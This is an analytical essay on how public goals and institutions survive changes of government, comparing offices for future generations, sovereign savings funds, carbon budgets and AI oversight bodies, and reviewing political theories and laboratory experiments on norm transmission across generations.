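# How institutions transmit goals across generations, and what AI oversight regimes can borrow

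## What it means for a public goal to survive a change of government

In 2001 the Israeli parliament created a commissioner to represent people not yet born, and the Norwegian parliament adopted a rule limiting how much of the country's oil fund a government may spend in a year. Israel's commissioner served one five-year term and was not replaced before the post was abolished in 2010 (Rose and Hoffmann, *Democratic Governance for the Future*, 2026). Rival Norwegian governments have kept the spending rule, and in 2025 the IMF still described annual withdrawals of around 3 percent of the fund's value.

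Both measures were meant to solve the same problem. Saving a country's oil wealth or cutting its greenhouse gas emissions takes decades, while political turnover, the replacement of the people or parties who control a government, comes every few years. Governments also have strong reasons to put off long-term goals. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, lists the usual ones: voters care more about the near future, politicians need results to show before the next election, interest groups lobby for what they want now, and future people have no vote. Some democracies have responded by creating offices and rules meant to hold a goal steady whoever wins. These arrangements succeed if they achieve goal persistence, which means that the goal still guides what public bodies do after turnover. This requires more than the office's continued existence.

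### Organisation, text and conduct

The organisation that pursues a goal, the legal text that states it, and the conduct that serves it can each outlast a government. They often survive together, but one can last without the others.

Suppose a parliament founds a Lake Office with thirty staff and writes into its statute that the lake must stay fit to drink from for a hundred years. Ten years later the opposition wins an election. The new ministers might leave the statute in place but never appoint a director and move the staff to other departments, so that only the text survives. Or they might repeal the statute and close the office, and the lake might stay clean anyway because the towns on the shore have already built treatment plants and no mayor dares to switch them off. The conduct would then survive without the statute or the office. A subtler government would keep the statute, appoint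 a director from the boating trade and have the staff spend their days licensing marinas. The office would keep its building, budget and name while the water got worse.

The marina case is an example of mandate drift: a body survives while the purpose it serves in practice changes.

Empty posts are fairly common. Israeli law still required a commissioner for several years after the only one had left, so anyone who checked only the statutes in 2008 would have thought the office was still active. According to Rose, France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, created in 1993, also continued to exist on paper after its first term.

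Mandate drift is harder to spot because no vote or date marks it. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, distinguish two ways an institution can change while its formal rules stay the same. In what they call drift, circumstances change but the rules do not, as when a new pollutant reaches the lake and the Lake Office has no power to regulate it. In conversion, people redirect the existing rules to new ends, as the boating director did. "Mandate drift" here covers both, because the goal is lost either way. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that work on these processes had not produced clear empirical indicators. To show that a mandate has drifted, an observer needs a firm statement of the original purpose and a record of what the body actually does, and for many bodies one or the other is missing.

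Vague purposes make this worse. Anderson's *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations* points out that people can read "the interests of future generations" very differently. The phrase could justify protecting ecosystems, but also economic growth, national security, new roads or restrictions on abortion. The Hungarian official responsible for future generations counted cultural heritage and bioethics as part of the job, including the use of human embryos in product testing. Without a more exact text, it is hard to say whether that was drift or a fair reading of the mandate. Departures from a numerical goal are easier to detect because they show up in the accounts.

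Even so, the text can change without a retreat from the goal. Anderson reports that when Welsh politicians drafted a law on sustainable development, they found that most people had no idea what the term meant, so they replaced it in the title with "well-being of future generations". The contents of the bill stayed essentially the same.

### Offices, funds and climate budgets

The older institutions compared with AI oversight bodies fall into three families.

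The first family consists of offices for future generations. Rose defines them as staffed public bodies with a guaranteed route into government or parliament, whose job is to bring the presumed interests of future people into decisions across policy areas. Rose's earlier study found 25 of them. Nine were what Rose calls independent guardians, whose members usually owe their posts to expertise and may not hold political office at the same time. Finland's Committee for the Future, by contrast, is made up of 17 sitting members of parliament. Most guardians can advise, publish and recommend. A few have had hard power, meaning an instrument the other party cannot ignore, such as a veto that delays a bill, a right to sue, or a right to make officials justify rejecting a recommendation.

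Chartered savings funds control money rather than shape debate. A law directs a temporary income, usually from oil or minerals, into a fund, and a fiscal rule (a standing limit on what a government may spend, borrow or withdraw) caps what may come out. Norway and Alaska have the best-known examples. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance explains in *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework* that withdrawals should over time follow the fund's expected real return, which is its return after inflation. If a fund earns a real return *r* each year and the government withdraws a share *w*, the fund's purchasing power changes by roughly *r* − *w* a year, leaving new deposits aside. When *w* equals *r*, the next generation inherits as much as this one did. With a return of 3 percent and withdrawals of 4 percent, the fund shrinks by about 1 percent a year, and about 60 percent of it is left after fifty years.

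Norway lowered the expected return on its oil fund from 4 to 3 percent in 2017 because returns were falling, and keeping the old number would have meant giving up the purpose of its spending rule. As newsinenglish.no noted at the time, the finance minister who proposed a lower rate came from a party that had wanted for years to spend more of the oil money. This is a very clear example of goal persistence, since a successor with both the power and a stated wish to loosen the rule proposed tightening it.

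Carbon budgets are the newest of the three. A carbon budget is a legal cap on a country's total greenhouse gas emissions over a fixed period, usually five years. Britain and New Zealand have put these budgets into framework laws, which set long-term goals and make particular institutions responsible for them. Parliaments are increasingly passing such laws, as Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) describe in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Lawmakers set each carbon budget well before it takes effect, so the government that has to meet it is often not the one that chose it. The design therefore allows for changes of government, and because the caps are published, the public can see when a government misses one.

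### AI oversight bodies

An AI oversight body is a public or chartered body that tests, monitors or regulates the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science and technology ministry, studies the capabilities and social effects of advanced models, and develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. In one evaluation, its researchers gave cyber tasks to models that anyone can download and to closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Recent downloadable models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

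The comparison with 2025 is possible only because somebody ran comparable tests that year. Much of the value of such a body comes from continuity, with staff who remember the last round and companies that are used to handing over their models. A new government can break this continuity without repealing anything. Developers release new models every few months, so even a one-year gap means that many models reach the public untested by the state.

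The American counterpart shows how vulnerable such a body can be. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by November 2026 it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. One director resigned that July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had come to report informally to the White House. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

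Of the three meanings of survival, the centre meets the first as an organisation that still exists. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, so at that point it had no statute of its own. Whether its conduct has survived is harder to judge. Its silence is a real change, because outsiders can no longer check the work, and critics fear that officials will soften findings the industry dislikes. But the staff may well be testing models as before and passing the results on in private, and some people think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. For now, it is only a possible case of mandate drift. The new names are weak evidence either way, as the Welsh bill shows.

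### Survivors and newcomers

Two errors run through nearly all the evidence on lasting institutions, and both make durability look easier to design than it is.

One problem is survivorship bias. People study what they can see, and a surviving institution has a website, a staff and an annual report, while an abolished one has at most an archive. Norway's fund is famous partly because it still exists. Rose did better than most by comparing eight guardians, four surviving and four abolished. Six of the eight rested on primary law, meaning an act of parliament or something stronger. Four of those six survived, and the two in Israel and Hungary were abolished. The remaining two had only secondary law (rules made under an act), and both were abolished. These figures suggest that primary law helps but doesn't guarantee survival, which a study of the four survivors alone would have missed. With only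 eight cases, one more abolition would change the picture a good deal.

Including the abolished offices in the count does not entirely fix the problem either. The count still omits failed attempts to found an office, and Rose concedes that nobody knows how many there have been. Deciding whether an office was abolished also takes judgement. Hungary replaced its ombudsman for future generations with a weaker deputy commissioner, which Rose records as one guardian abolished and another created. Another scholar could call it a single office that survived in reduced form, and the tally would then be three abolished out of seven.

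The other error is to assume that young bodies have already shown they can last. In Rose's sample, the abolished guardians had lasted 5.5 years on average, while the surviving ones had reached an average age of 15 by the end of 2023. The second figure measures age so far, not lifespan, so the comparison doesn't show that the surviving offices are a sturdier kind. Their ages also vary widely. Canada's commissioner had been at work since 1996, while the Welsh one had started only in 2016 and was younger at the time of the count than Britain's Sustainable Development Commission had been when the government closed it.

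Survival is probably better measured in changes of government than in years. Every abolition in the sample happened close to a change of government, which suggests that an office is mostly at risk at those moments. A guardian that has spent twenty years under one party has hardly been tested. Suppose a body has a one-in-three chance (an invented figure) of being closed at each change of government. It has a two-in-three chance of surviving the first change, but only about a one-in-five chance of surviving four. Three such bodies would all survive their first change about 30 percent of the time, and their design would then look sound to anyone writing about them just afterwards. AI oversight bodies, the oldest of which date from 2023, are all at this stage.

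### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all three meanings of survival. Theory offers reasons why a successor might keep an inherited goal it could drop, which gives observers something to look for, but a coherent model may not describe any actual government. Laboratory experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can replace a group's members one at a time and vary a single condition, but the groups last only hours and little is at stake. Survival statistics on agencies, laws and constitutions are the best remedy for survivorship bias because they include many that ended. However, they mostly record whether an organisation or text still exists, so a body whose mandate has drifted counts as a success. Court rulings and cross-country studies of legal independence help to show how well formal protection works when a government wants to remove someone,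 though countries that grant such protection differ from the rest in many other ways. Case comparisons can examine motives and conduct closely, but only in a handful of offices. Financial and legislative records measure conduct most directly, through money withdrawn and caps met or missed, but few countries have such rules. For AI oversight bodies, there are only about three years of announcements, budgets and news reports, so most of what can be said about their durability relies on analogies with older institutions.

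## Theories of why a successor keeps or drops an inherited goal

A new government can usually repeal what the old one enacted. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a ruler who can free himself from a law whenever he likes is not bound by it. Constitutional lawyers tend to answer that courts will enforce the law, but Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, points out that this doesn't explain why a popular president obeys judges, who command no troops. James Madison had the same worry about the American constitution and called written limits on government "parchment barriers". Yet governments do keep inherited commitments they dislike, and several competing theories try to explain why.

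### The cost of reversal and the gain from it

To compare the theories, suppose a successor's gain from reversing an inherited goal is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 10. The gain might be money to spend, votes, or the pleasure of undoing a rival's work. Reversal also has drawbacks, such as lost parliamentary time, lawsuits, protests and frightened investors, which can be measured on the same scale. The successor reverses the goal only if the gain exceeds the drawbacks. If the drawbacks total 8, the goal survives 80 percent of changes of government. If each successor's gain is independent of the others, the goal survives five changes with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Increasing the drawbacks to 9.5 raises survival to 95 percent per change and about 77 percent over five.

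Lowering the largest possible gain works just as well. If it falls from 10 to 8.4 while the cost stays at 8, the goal again survives about 95 percent of changes.

A goal's survival depends on the lowest-cost way to abandon it. Suppose repeal costs 9.5, but a minister can, at a cost of 6, leave the law alone and appoint a director who ignores its purpose, as happened at the Lake Office. The goal then has only a 60 percent chance of surviving each change, and about an 8 percent chance of surviving five.

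### Why even a friendly successor may reverse

A successor can abandon a commitment without being hostile to it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assume that everyone agrees on what is good for society and that officials understand the effects of their policies. Even so, officials who pick the best policy at each moment can end up with a worse result than officials who follow a fixed rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, calls this surprising because it holds even in a society of identical households, which have no conflicts of interest.

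Their best-known example is a flood plain. Society is better off if nobody builds there, so the government announces that it will never pay for dams and levees to protect houses in the area. If people believed this, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best choice for whoever is in office. So they build, and the government then builds the levees.

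The general version has two periods. The government sets policy π₁ today and π₂ tomorrow, and the public makes choices x₁ and x₂. Today's choice x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. By tomorrow people have already made that choice, so the government considers only how π₂ affects social welfare *S* directly and through x₂. A plan made in advance would also take account of a further term:

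(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

Tomorrow's policy can affect welfare by changing what people do today. Unless this effect is zero, the plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Inflation works the same way in their model. Unemployment drops below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so officials are always tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly. People learn to expect this, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no less unemployment.

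Climate policy seems to fit this pattern well. Firms build low-carbon plants if they expect carbon prices to stay high for decades. Once the plants are running, a government can please voters by cutting the price, since the owners won't tear the plants down. An oil fund fits less well, because the temptation to spend it comes mostly from a conflict between people alive now and future generations, and would exist even if nobody made plans around the spending rule.

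Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new monetary and fiscal rules take effect only after two years. This delay makes reversal harder. It also makes reversal less rewarding, because people have time to adjust before the new rule applies and the policymaker gains nothing from surprise.

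Another way to reduce the gain from reversing a policy is to delegate the decision to someone who would gain less from reversing it. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued that society can do better with a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and independent central banks are now the standard example of delegation. The minister is as tempted as before but no longer makes the decision. Levinson objects that the delegate must continue to want the original outcome, and that successors must leave the delegate in charge. Many theorists assume that they will. A minister who can dismiss the delegate can still reverse the policy by first replacing the delegate.

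### Politicians who expect to lose

The political scientist Terry Moe argues in *Power and Political Institutions* that institutions often serve some people at the expense of others, and that rational choice theorists have been too quick to see them as cooperation that benefits everyone. His theory of agency design starts from the assumption that politicians know their rivals will one day take over. De Figueiredo (2001) explains and then revises this argument in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*.

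Today's political winners can design a new agency however they like, but they don't own it, and the next winners may wreck it. So they protect it in advance by writing detailed mandates and procedures, hiring professionals who will guard their own autonomy, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role. These protections make reversal harder, but they also stop the agency's supporters from adjusting it, and Moe concludes that politics makes public agencies clumsy by design. Levinson gives the example of the Administrative Procedure Act, which Democrats in Congress passed in 1946, when they expected to lose the presidency. Some scholars read it as an attempt to make it hard for agencies to move away from New Deal policies.

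A statute insulates an agency only if it is hard to repeal. In the United States, many people can block a new law, so a protected agency tends to stay protected. In a parliamentary system, a majority can repeal the protection along with the policy, so Moe and Michael Caldwell expect this method to fail there. Britain, New Zealand and Norway all have parliamentary systems, so if their long-term goals have lasted, something other than the difficulty of legislating has probably helped.

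Even in the United States, insulation can fail. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalist Party tried to keep power through the courts. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges and, in Levinson's account, frightened the Supreme Court into submission.

De Figueiredo's complaint is that Moe treats electoral uncertainty as a constant. In his model, two groups compete for power again and again. The winner of each round runs its own programme and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A group gets 1 when only its own programme is running, 0 when only the rival's is, and β, a number between 0 and 1, when both are. If a group ever overturns the other's programme, the other retaliates at every later opportunity. Let *p* be a group's chance of winning any round, and δ the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one.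 Leaving the rival's programme alone is then worthwhile if

β ≥ 1 − δ(1 − p).

With δ at 0.9, a group with even odds of winning will leave its rival's programme alone only if β is at least 0.55. For a group that wins 90 percent of the time, β must be at least 0.91, because that group has little to fear from retaliation. Close competition can therefore protect inherited programmes, although Moe saw uncertainty as the reason for sabotage. The disagreement is partly about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo measures it by how close the odds are to even, and accepts that Moe's intuition holds if it just means a poor chance of winning.

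In a second version of the model, each group can make its programme permanent the first time it wins, but the programme then works less well. Groups that rarely win are the most likely to do this. Roughly, a party that expects to govern one year in ten does better with a permanent programme at 70 percent of its full value than with one at full value that its rival shuts down the other nine years, while the opposite is true for a party that expects to govern nine years in ten. De Figueiredo thinks this explains Moe's main examples, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, because the environmentalists and consumer groups behind them had seldom held power.

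Strong protection can also provoke the people it constrains. Ministers have little reason to close a guardian's office if it can only publish reports, but much more if it can delay their bills. This is one argument that strong guardians cannot be created or cannot last.

### Goals that gather defenders

Policy feedback takes longer to work than insulation and needs less foresight from the founders. Levinson describes it by drawing on the political scientists Paul Pierson and Eric Patashnik. A programme starts paying people, or leads them to invest in ways that make sense only while it lasts. They come to depend on it and organise to defend it, so a successor who wants to end it has to take something away from them. American pensions and the tax deduction for mortgage interest have defenders of this kind. Patashnik's work suggests that emissions trading has a political advantage over a carbon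 tax, even if the tax is more efficient, because trading gives firms a stake in keeping the system.

Besides making a policy harder to reverse, feedback can reduce the number of people who want to reverse it. When a town bans smoking in public places, some smokers quit and others move away, so fewer people oppose the ban ten years later. Airline deregulation divided a previously united industry, which made a return to the old cartel less likely.

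Feedback takes time to protect a goal, though, so the goal is still at risk in the early years. If the cost of reversal starts at 8 and rises by half a point with each change of government, the goal has a 58 percent chance of surviving five changes, compared with 33 percent if the cost stays at 8. The risk at the first change is the same in both cases. Feedback can also weaken a goal, because a policy may anger people enough that they organise against it.

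Long-term goals face a further difficulty because future people can't organise. Only people alive today can defend these goals, and they defend what they themselves receive. A savings fund that pays residents a yearly dividend will gain many supporters, but they may care more about a bigger dividend than about a bigger fund.

Levinson adds a reason why bodies that make many decisions may outlast single policies. He imagines a university faculty split into two hostile camps that could never agree on any one appointment. Both may still accept an appointments committee, because endless fighting would be worse and each expects to win some of the time. Abolishing the committee over one bad decision would mean losing the good ones too. A guardian with a single purpose lacks this protection, because a government that dislikes the purpose gives up nothing else by closing the office.

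Levinson concludes that formal entrenchment, such as a clause in a constitution, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a commitment to last. Politicians can ignore or reinterpret the text, and a subsidy with strong political defenders can last without a special clause. In a reply, the law professor Josh Chafetz argues that this account leaves out political morality, since some people obey constitutional limits because they believe they ought to. That is plausible but hard to check. The best evidence would be a government that kept a goal when dropping it would have been easy and popular.

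### Procedures turned to other ends

Durability may also work against an inherited goal. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, makes this case with a formal model of governments that rely on AI for administrative decisions. Because AI systems are uncertain and sometimes fail in ways that are hard to see, agencies surround them with fixed criteria, approval steps and records. These make open violations of the law easier to catch, but they also make it easier to predict what will be approved. When a later government with other aims inherits them, its officials can learn what passes review and pursue purposes the founders would have rejected while still following the procedures.

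In the model, a government decides how widely to use such a system and how far to standardise it. Then an election brings in a successor, who may be democratic or autocratic. Standardisation reduces open abuse, but each increase reduces it by less than the last. It also makes quiet misuse easier, especially when the government uses the system widely. Past a certain point, further standardisation can do more harm than good. A later democratic government may repair only part of the damage, because rebuilding a large administrative system is expensive.

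Peterson's safeguards are limits on access, a separation between the people who review decisions and those who carry them out, and quick ways to challenge and reverse a decision. He does not recommend keeping fewer records. The model has no supporting data, and its main result depends on standardised rules leaving enough grey areas to exploit. Peterson accepts that the danger may disappear if clearer rules shrink the grey areas fast enough.

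The model is about agencies that use AI, not bodies that oversee AI developers, but much the same could happen to any body with a stable approval process. Good procedures may give a successor more to gain from keeping the body and redirecting it, so the mandate could drift while the institution still appears to work well.

### Whether the dead should bind the living

Even if founders can make a goal last, perhaps they shouldn't. Jefferson argued this in a letter to Madison in September 1789, writing that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" (usufruct is the right to use property without owning it). He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that time, and that enforcing one longer would be an act of force.

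Madison valued stability more. He had argued in *The Federalist* that frequent appeals to the people would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age. Stable rules also free people to govern instead of fighting about how to govern. But Levinson warns that a lasting commitment may also be one faction's way of extending its power over everyone else, and that it is hard to tell when this is happening.

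One reply to Jefferson is that most of these rules can be revised. A law that takes two years to change, or a statute that a later parliament can amend, delays the living but still lets them decide. A rigid text would have prevented Norway from lowering the expected return on its oil fund. The reply gets weaker as the rules get harder to change. In the example, a cost of 10 would make every goal permanent, including the mistaken ones.

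A better reply, at least for savings and the climate, is that the living can bind later people far more tightly by leaving them fewer options. No future parliament can undo the spending of an oil fund or the loss of an ice sheet. Jefferson's own metaphor supports this reply, since someone with a usufruct may use the property but not ruin it. He also thought it wrong for one generation to leave its debts to the next. The reply is a weaker defence of a guardian with a broad mandate. An office that imposes its founders' views on bioethics is preserving an opinion that later people may reasonably not share.

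### What each theory predicts

The theories overlap, but each implies something that the record of real institutions could contradict.

| Theory | What it changes | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Mainly the gain | Governments abandon goals they still share, especially after others have invested in reliance on them. Delays and independent decision-makers make this rarer. |
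| Insulation | The cost | Bodies with a statute outlast those without one, mainly in countries where laws are hard to repeal. |
| Reciprocity between parties | The cost | Goals last longer when parties are evenly matched, and are at risk when one party expects to dominate. |
| Policy feedback | Both | The risk of reversal falls with age, and falls fastest where organised groups benefit. |
| Many decisions in one body | The cost | Bodies that settle many questions outlast those with a single purpose. |
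| Moral obligation | The cost, as the successor feels it | Some governments keep goals that they could drop cheaply and with public support. |
| Peterson's model | The gain from redirecting a body | Procedures survive while their purpose changes, most often where they are highly standardised and challenges are slow. |

Some of these predictions are easy to confirm by mistake. Policy feedback implies that the hazard rate, the chance that a body existing at the start of a period ends during it, falls over time. But a mixture of strong and weak bodies produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all new bodies have a reversal cost of 6 and half a cost of 9.5, and that these costs never change. About 22 percent of the bodies end at the first change of government, but only about 15 percent of those that reach the third change end then. The rate falls because the weak bodies tend to end earlier,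 even though no individual body becomes safer.

Insulation has the opposite problem. If founders protect a body most heavily when they expect powerful enemies, heavily protected bodies may be abolished more often than others even though the protection helps. A fair test must compare bodies that faced similar opposition.

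## Laboratory experiments with groups whose members are replaced

In a laboratory, researchers can set up similar small groups and give only half of them extra protection, which nobody does with real offices. When they replace the members one at a time, each replacement counts as a generation.

### A false norm in a dark room

In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move by a few centimetres. In 1936 the psychologist Sherif had confederates, people secretly working for the experimenter, announce exaggerated distances, and most of the real participants gave similar estimates. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell extended the experiment by replacing group members. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) describes one version, which began with two confederates and one real participant. Newcomers replaced the confederates one at a time, and the replacements continued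 after both had left. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that clear traces of the exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Estimates then returned to those of groups that had never heard a confederate.

In a group of three, two further replacements remove everyone who sat with a confederate, so the norm seems to have persisted after those members left, though not for long.

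*Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports that Jacobs and Campbell concluded from the decay that any belief that persists must have some value of its own. They argued that social influence can't preserve an arbitrary tradition when people keep drifting back towards what comes naturally. But their task made the norm unusually hard to preserve, because every newcomer could look at the light and see that the others were exaggerating, while someone who inherits a savings rule can't check it at a glance.

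In 1971 Weick and Gilfillan gave their groups strategies for solving a task, rather than a false belief. The groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one. Successors may therefore drop a laborious method even if they accept its aim.

Caldwell and Eve tested whether people stick more closely to an inherited practice when they can't easily tell how well an alternative would do. They ran 20 chains of five people, who each had seven minutes to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Participants first saw photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The experimenters had built the first towers in each chain, to either a square or a three-legged design. Everyone earned £1 plus 50p for every 10 centimetres of height, but half the chains also heard that their tower would have to survive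 five minutes of structural tests before anyone measured it. The experimenter actually ran no tests and only sat beside the tower and waited.

With two chains excluded because their members probably had not believed the story, the last three builders in the "tested" chains still copied an average of about 2.2 of the original design's four features. Those in the other chains copied about 1.3, and their towers resembled their chain's own starting design no more than the rival one. Uncertainty about results had slowed change, but it did not especially protect the better design. The square towers were worse, and chains that started with them built shorter towers in both conditions. The same effect may help preserve long-term goals, because their results take decades to appear, whether or not those goals are mistaken.

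### Turning the task into an office

In 1977 Zucker repeated the experiment with the light but changed how she described the situation to participants. She asked some to think of it as an organisation in which people had different tasks and each position stayed the same when one person retired and another arrived. These groups passed on the exaggerated estimates more faithfully than groups in the original version. Zucker (1987) later described institutional behaviour as rule-like and as belonging to formal structures that are not tied to particular people.

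The office existed only in words, with no budget or statute, and a participant who ignored the norm risked little more than embarrassment. The result therefore gives some support to the theory that people keep inherited rules because they feel they ought to.

It is less clear why Zucker's instructions worked. Kashima stresses the continuity of the operation, while Mesoudi and Whiten suspect loyalty to a group. The first explanation would support creating permanent posts with defined duties, and the second would support building a strong sense of belonging among staff. The instructions conveyed both ideas, so the result can't show which explanation is right. The estimates were also false, so the sense of holding an office helped to preserve an error.

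### What older members tell newcomers

Successors can learn from a record of what their predecessors did or from their predecessors' advice. The economists Schotter and Sopher compared the two in a 2003 experiment described by Mesoudi and Whiten. Pairs of players each chose one of two options without communicating. They earned nothing unless their choices matched, but one option paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. Some pairs could see what every earlier pair had chosen and earned. Others received advice from the previous pair about which option to choose and why.

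When players received advice from their predecessors, both settled on the same option for long periods, interrupted by short bursts of change. When they had only the record of past decisions, their choices kept fluctuating. A file of past decisions may therefore be a poor substitute for a predecessor who explains them. But both players gained from choosing the same option, so the advice only had to help them coordinate. A minister who dislikes an inherited goal has less reason than these players did to listen to a predecessor's advice.

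Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004), in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, set advice against a small temptation. Their 278 participants, all students, worked in groups of four and had to agree each time whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents, but the group then had to sit idle for one, two or three minutes, depending on the session. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer arrived, for 10 to 15 generations. An anagram took about a minute on average, which gives these approximate earnings:

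| Idle time after a blue anagram | Red, cents per minute | Blue, cents per minute | What the six groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | 12.5 | Weak preference for blue, with much fluctuation |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 8.3 | General preference for red, with large shifts to blue in two groups |
| 3 minutes | 10 | 6.3 | Strong preference for red in every group by the fourth generation |

The groups learned to refuse the larger immediate payment, but reliably only when the long-run advantage was big. Older members instructed newcomers, sometimes with accurate explanations, false ones, or bare orders. How much this teaching contributed is uncertain. Mesoudi and Whiten point out that such replacement studies did not compare groups with a single person working alone for just as long, so the groups may have found the better choice partly through their own experience.

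Explanations tend to get lost as information passes from one generation to the next. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, showed this in chains of four generations, with about 90 American adults per generation for each story. The first generation read, for example, that purple berries were poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks, then wrote down what they would tell a Glerk child. Each later participant saw only one summary from the generation before.

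Over the generations, more summaries just told the child not to eat the berries, and fewer gave the reason. Readers became more likely to interpret the advice as a prohibition. The main study used five stories, each about a different danger, and participants rated on a six-point scale how much they agreed that the risky action was forbidden. The average across all five stories rose from 3.5 among people who had read only the original story to 4.3 in the fourth generation. When the berry story began with a flat ban instead, later summaries kept the ban, and some participants invented a reason for it.

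In another version, the berries were dangerous only to a different group, the Hibbles. The share of summaries that told Glerks not to eat them without giving a reason rose from 9 percent in the first generation to 44 percent in the fourth. This is a small example of mandate drift, since the rule grew stronger while losing its connection to its original purpose, and nobody had intended to change it.

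Partington and colleagues suggest that a rule whose reasons have disappeared may be easier to overturn, with the erosion of democratic conventions as a possible example, but they did not test this. Their participants never had to obey the rule or give anything up for it, so the study measures what people understood, not what they would have done.

### Leaving something for the next group

In another type of experiment, a whole new group replaces the old one and inherits what it left. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) gave groups of five a shared pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 percent chance that another would follow.

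When people decided individually, 68 percent took 10 units or fewer, a fair share, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, only four still had a full pool, and none reached the fourth generation with one. In 20 other games, the five members voted on how much each person should take and all took the median vote, and every pool survived.

Most of the difference between voting and individual choice follows from arithmetic. Suppose that in a group of five, cooperators always want 10 units and everyone else wants 20. A single greedy member then brings the total to 60 and destroys the pool. If each person cooperates independently with probability 0.68, the chance that all five do is 0.68⁵, or about 15 percent. Under the median vote, three cooperators are enough, and the chance of having at least three is about 81 percent. Voting also raised the share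 of cooperators to 88 percent, probably because people no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. With that share, the chance of saving the pool is about 99 percent.

To preserve the pool, the vote had to apply to everyone. In a further 20 games, it covered three members, while the other two chose freely how much to take. Hauser and colleagues used the participants' decisions to simulate longer games, in which 1.5 percent of the pools survived 15 generations under partial voting, compared with 84 percent under full voting.

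The one replication listed on FORRT's page for *Cooperating with the future* succeeded. It was part of a project by Camerer and colleagues (2018), *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, in which 13 of 21 experiments replicated and the effects averaged about half their original size. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) reports that voting also sustains cooperation when people are unsure how much they can safely take.

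Voting here lets a well-meaning majority restrain a minority, but it would not stop a majority that wanted to empty the pool. The experimenters also imposed the voting rule, and no generation could abolish it. A government that inherits a savings rule can usually repeal it, so the experiment does not test how to keep a rule in place, which is the part of the problem that entrenchment is supposed to solve.

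Other experiments have tried different ways of protecting later groups. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let members of a generation punish one another for contributing too little to a good that only later generations would enjoy. This was partly successful. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future*, gave participants a 50 percent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These participants left more for the next generation, which fits the idea that goals last when living people gain from them. But the effect disappeared when the researchers played recordings of people chatting, so it is not a very firm basis for designing an institution.

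### A member who speaks for later groups

The Japanese "future design" experiments most closely resemble real offices for future generations. Kamijo and colleagues had student groups of three make decisions that affected the groups after them. In some groups, one member had to represent future generations, a role the researchers called an "imaginary future person". Groups with such a member made more sustainable choices, according to *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (2021). Shahrier and colleagues later ran the game with members of the public in urban and rural Bangladesh.

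The people the deputy represented couldn't complain, reward or punish, so the assigned role itself seems to matter. But the deputy was a full member of a three-person group, and most real guardians can only advise decision-makers from outside. The experiment is therefore better evidence about including a representative of future generations among the decision-makers than about creating an office that publishes reports. Some participants may also have chosen the sustainable option because the role made it obvious what the researchers hoped to see.

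### Newcomers without an agenda

The newcomers in these studies arrive without a policy of their own, whereas a new government has often campaigned against the rule it inherits and has supporters who expect it to repeal that rule.

One older experiment did include open conflict. In 1983 Insko and colleagues had three groups of four people make and trade paper models, and replaced a member of each group about every 20 minutes. In some sessions the groups traded freely, while in others one group could confiscate what the others made. The weaker groups responded with strikes, slowdowns and sabotage, and the groups in the confiscation sessions produced and earned less than those that traded freely. Some theorists expect strong guardians to provoke similar resistance. But the conflict was between groups that existed side by side, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an opponent takes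 over the group that holds the norm.

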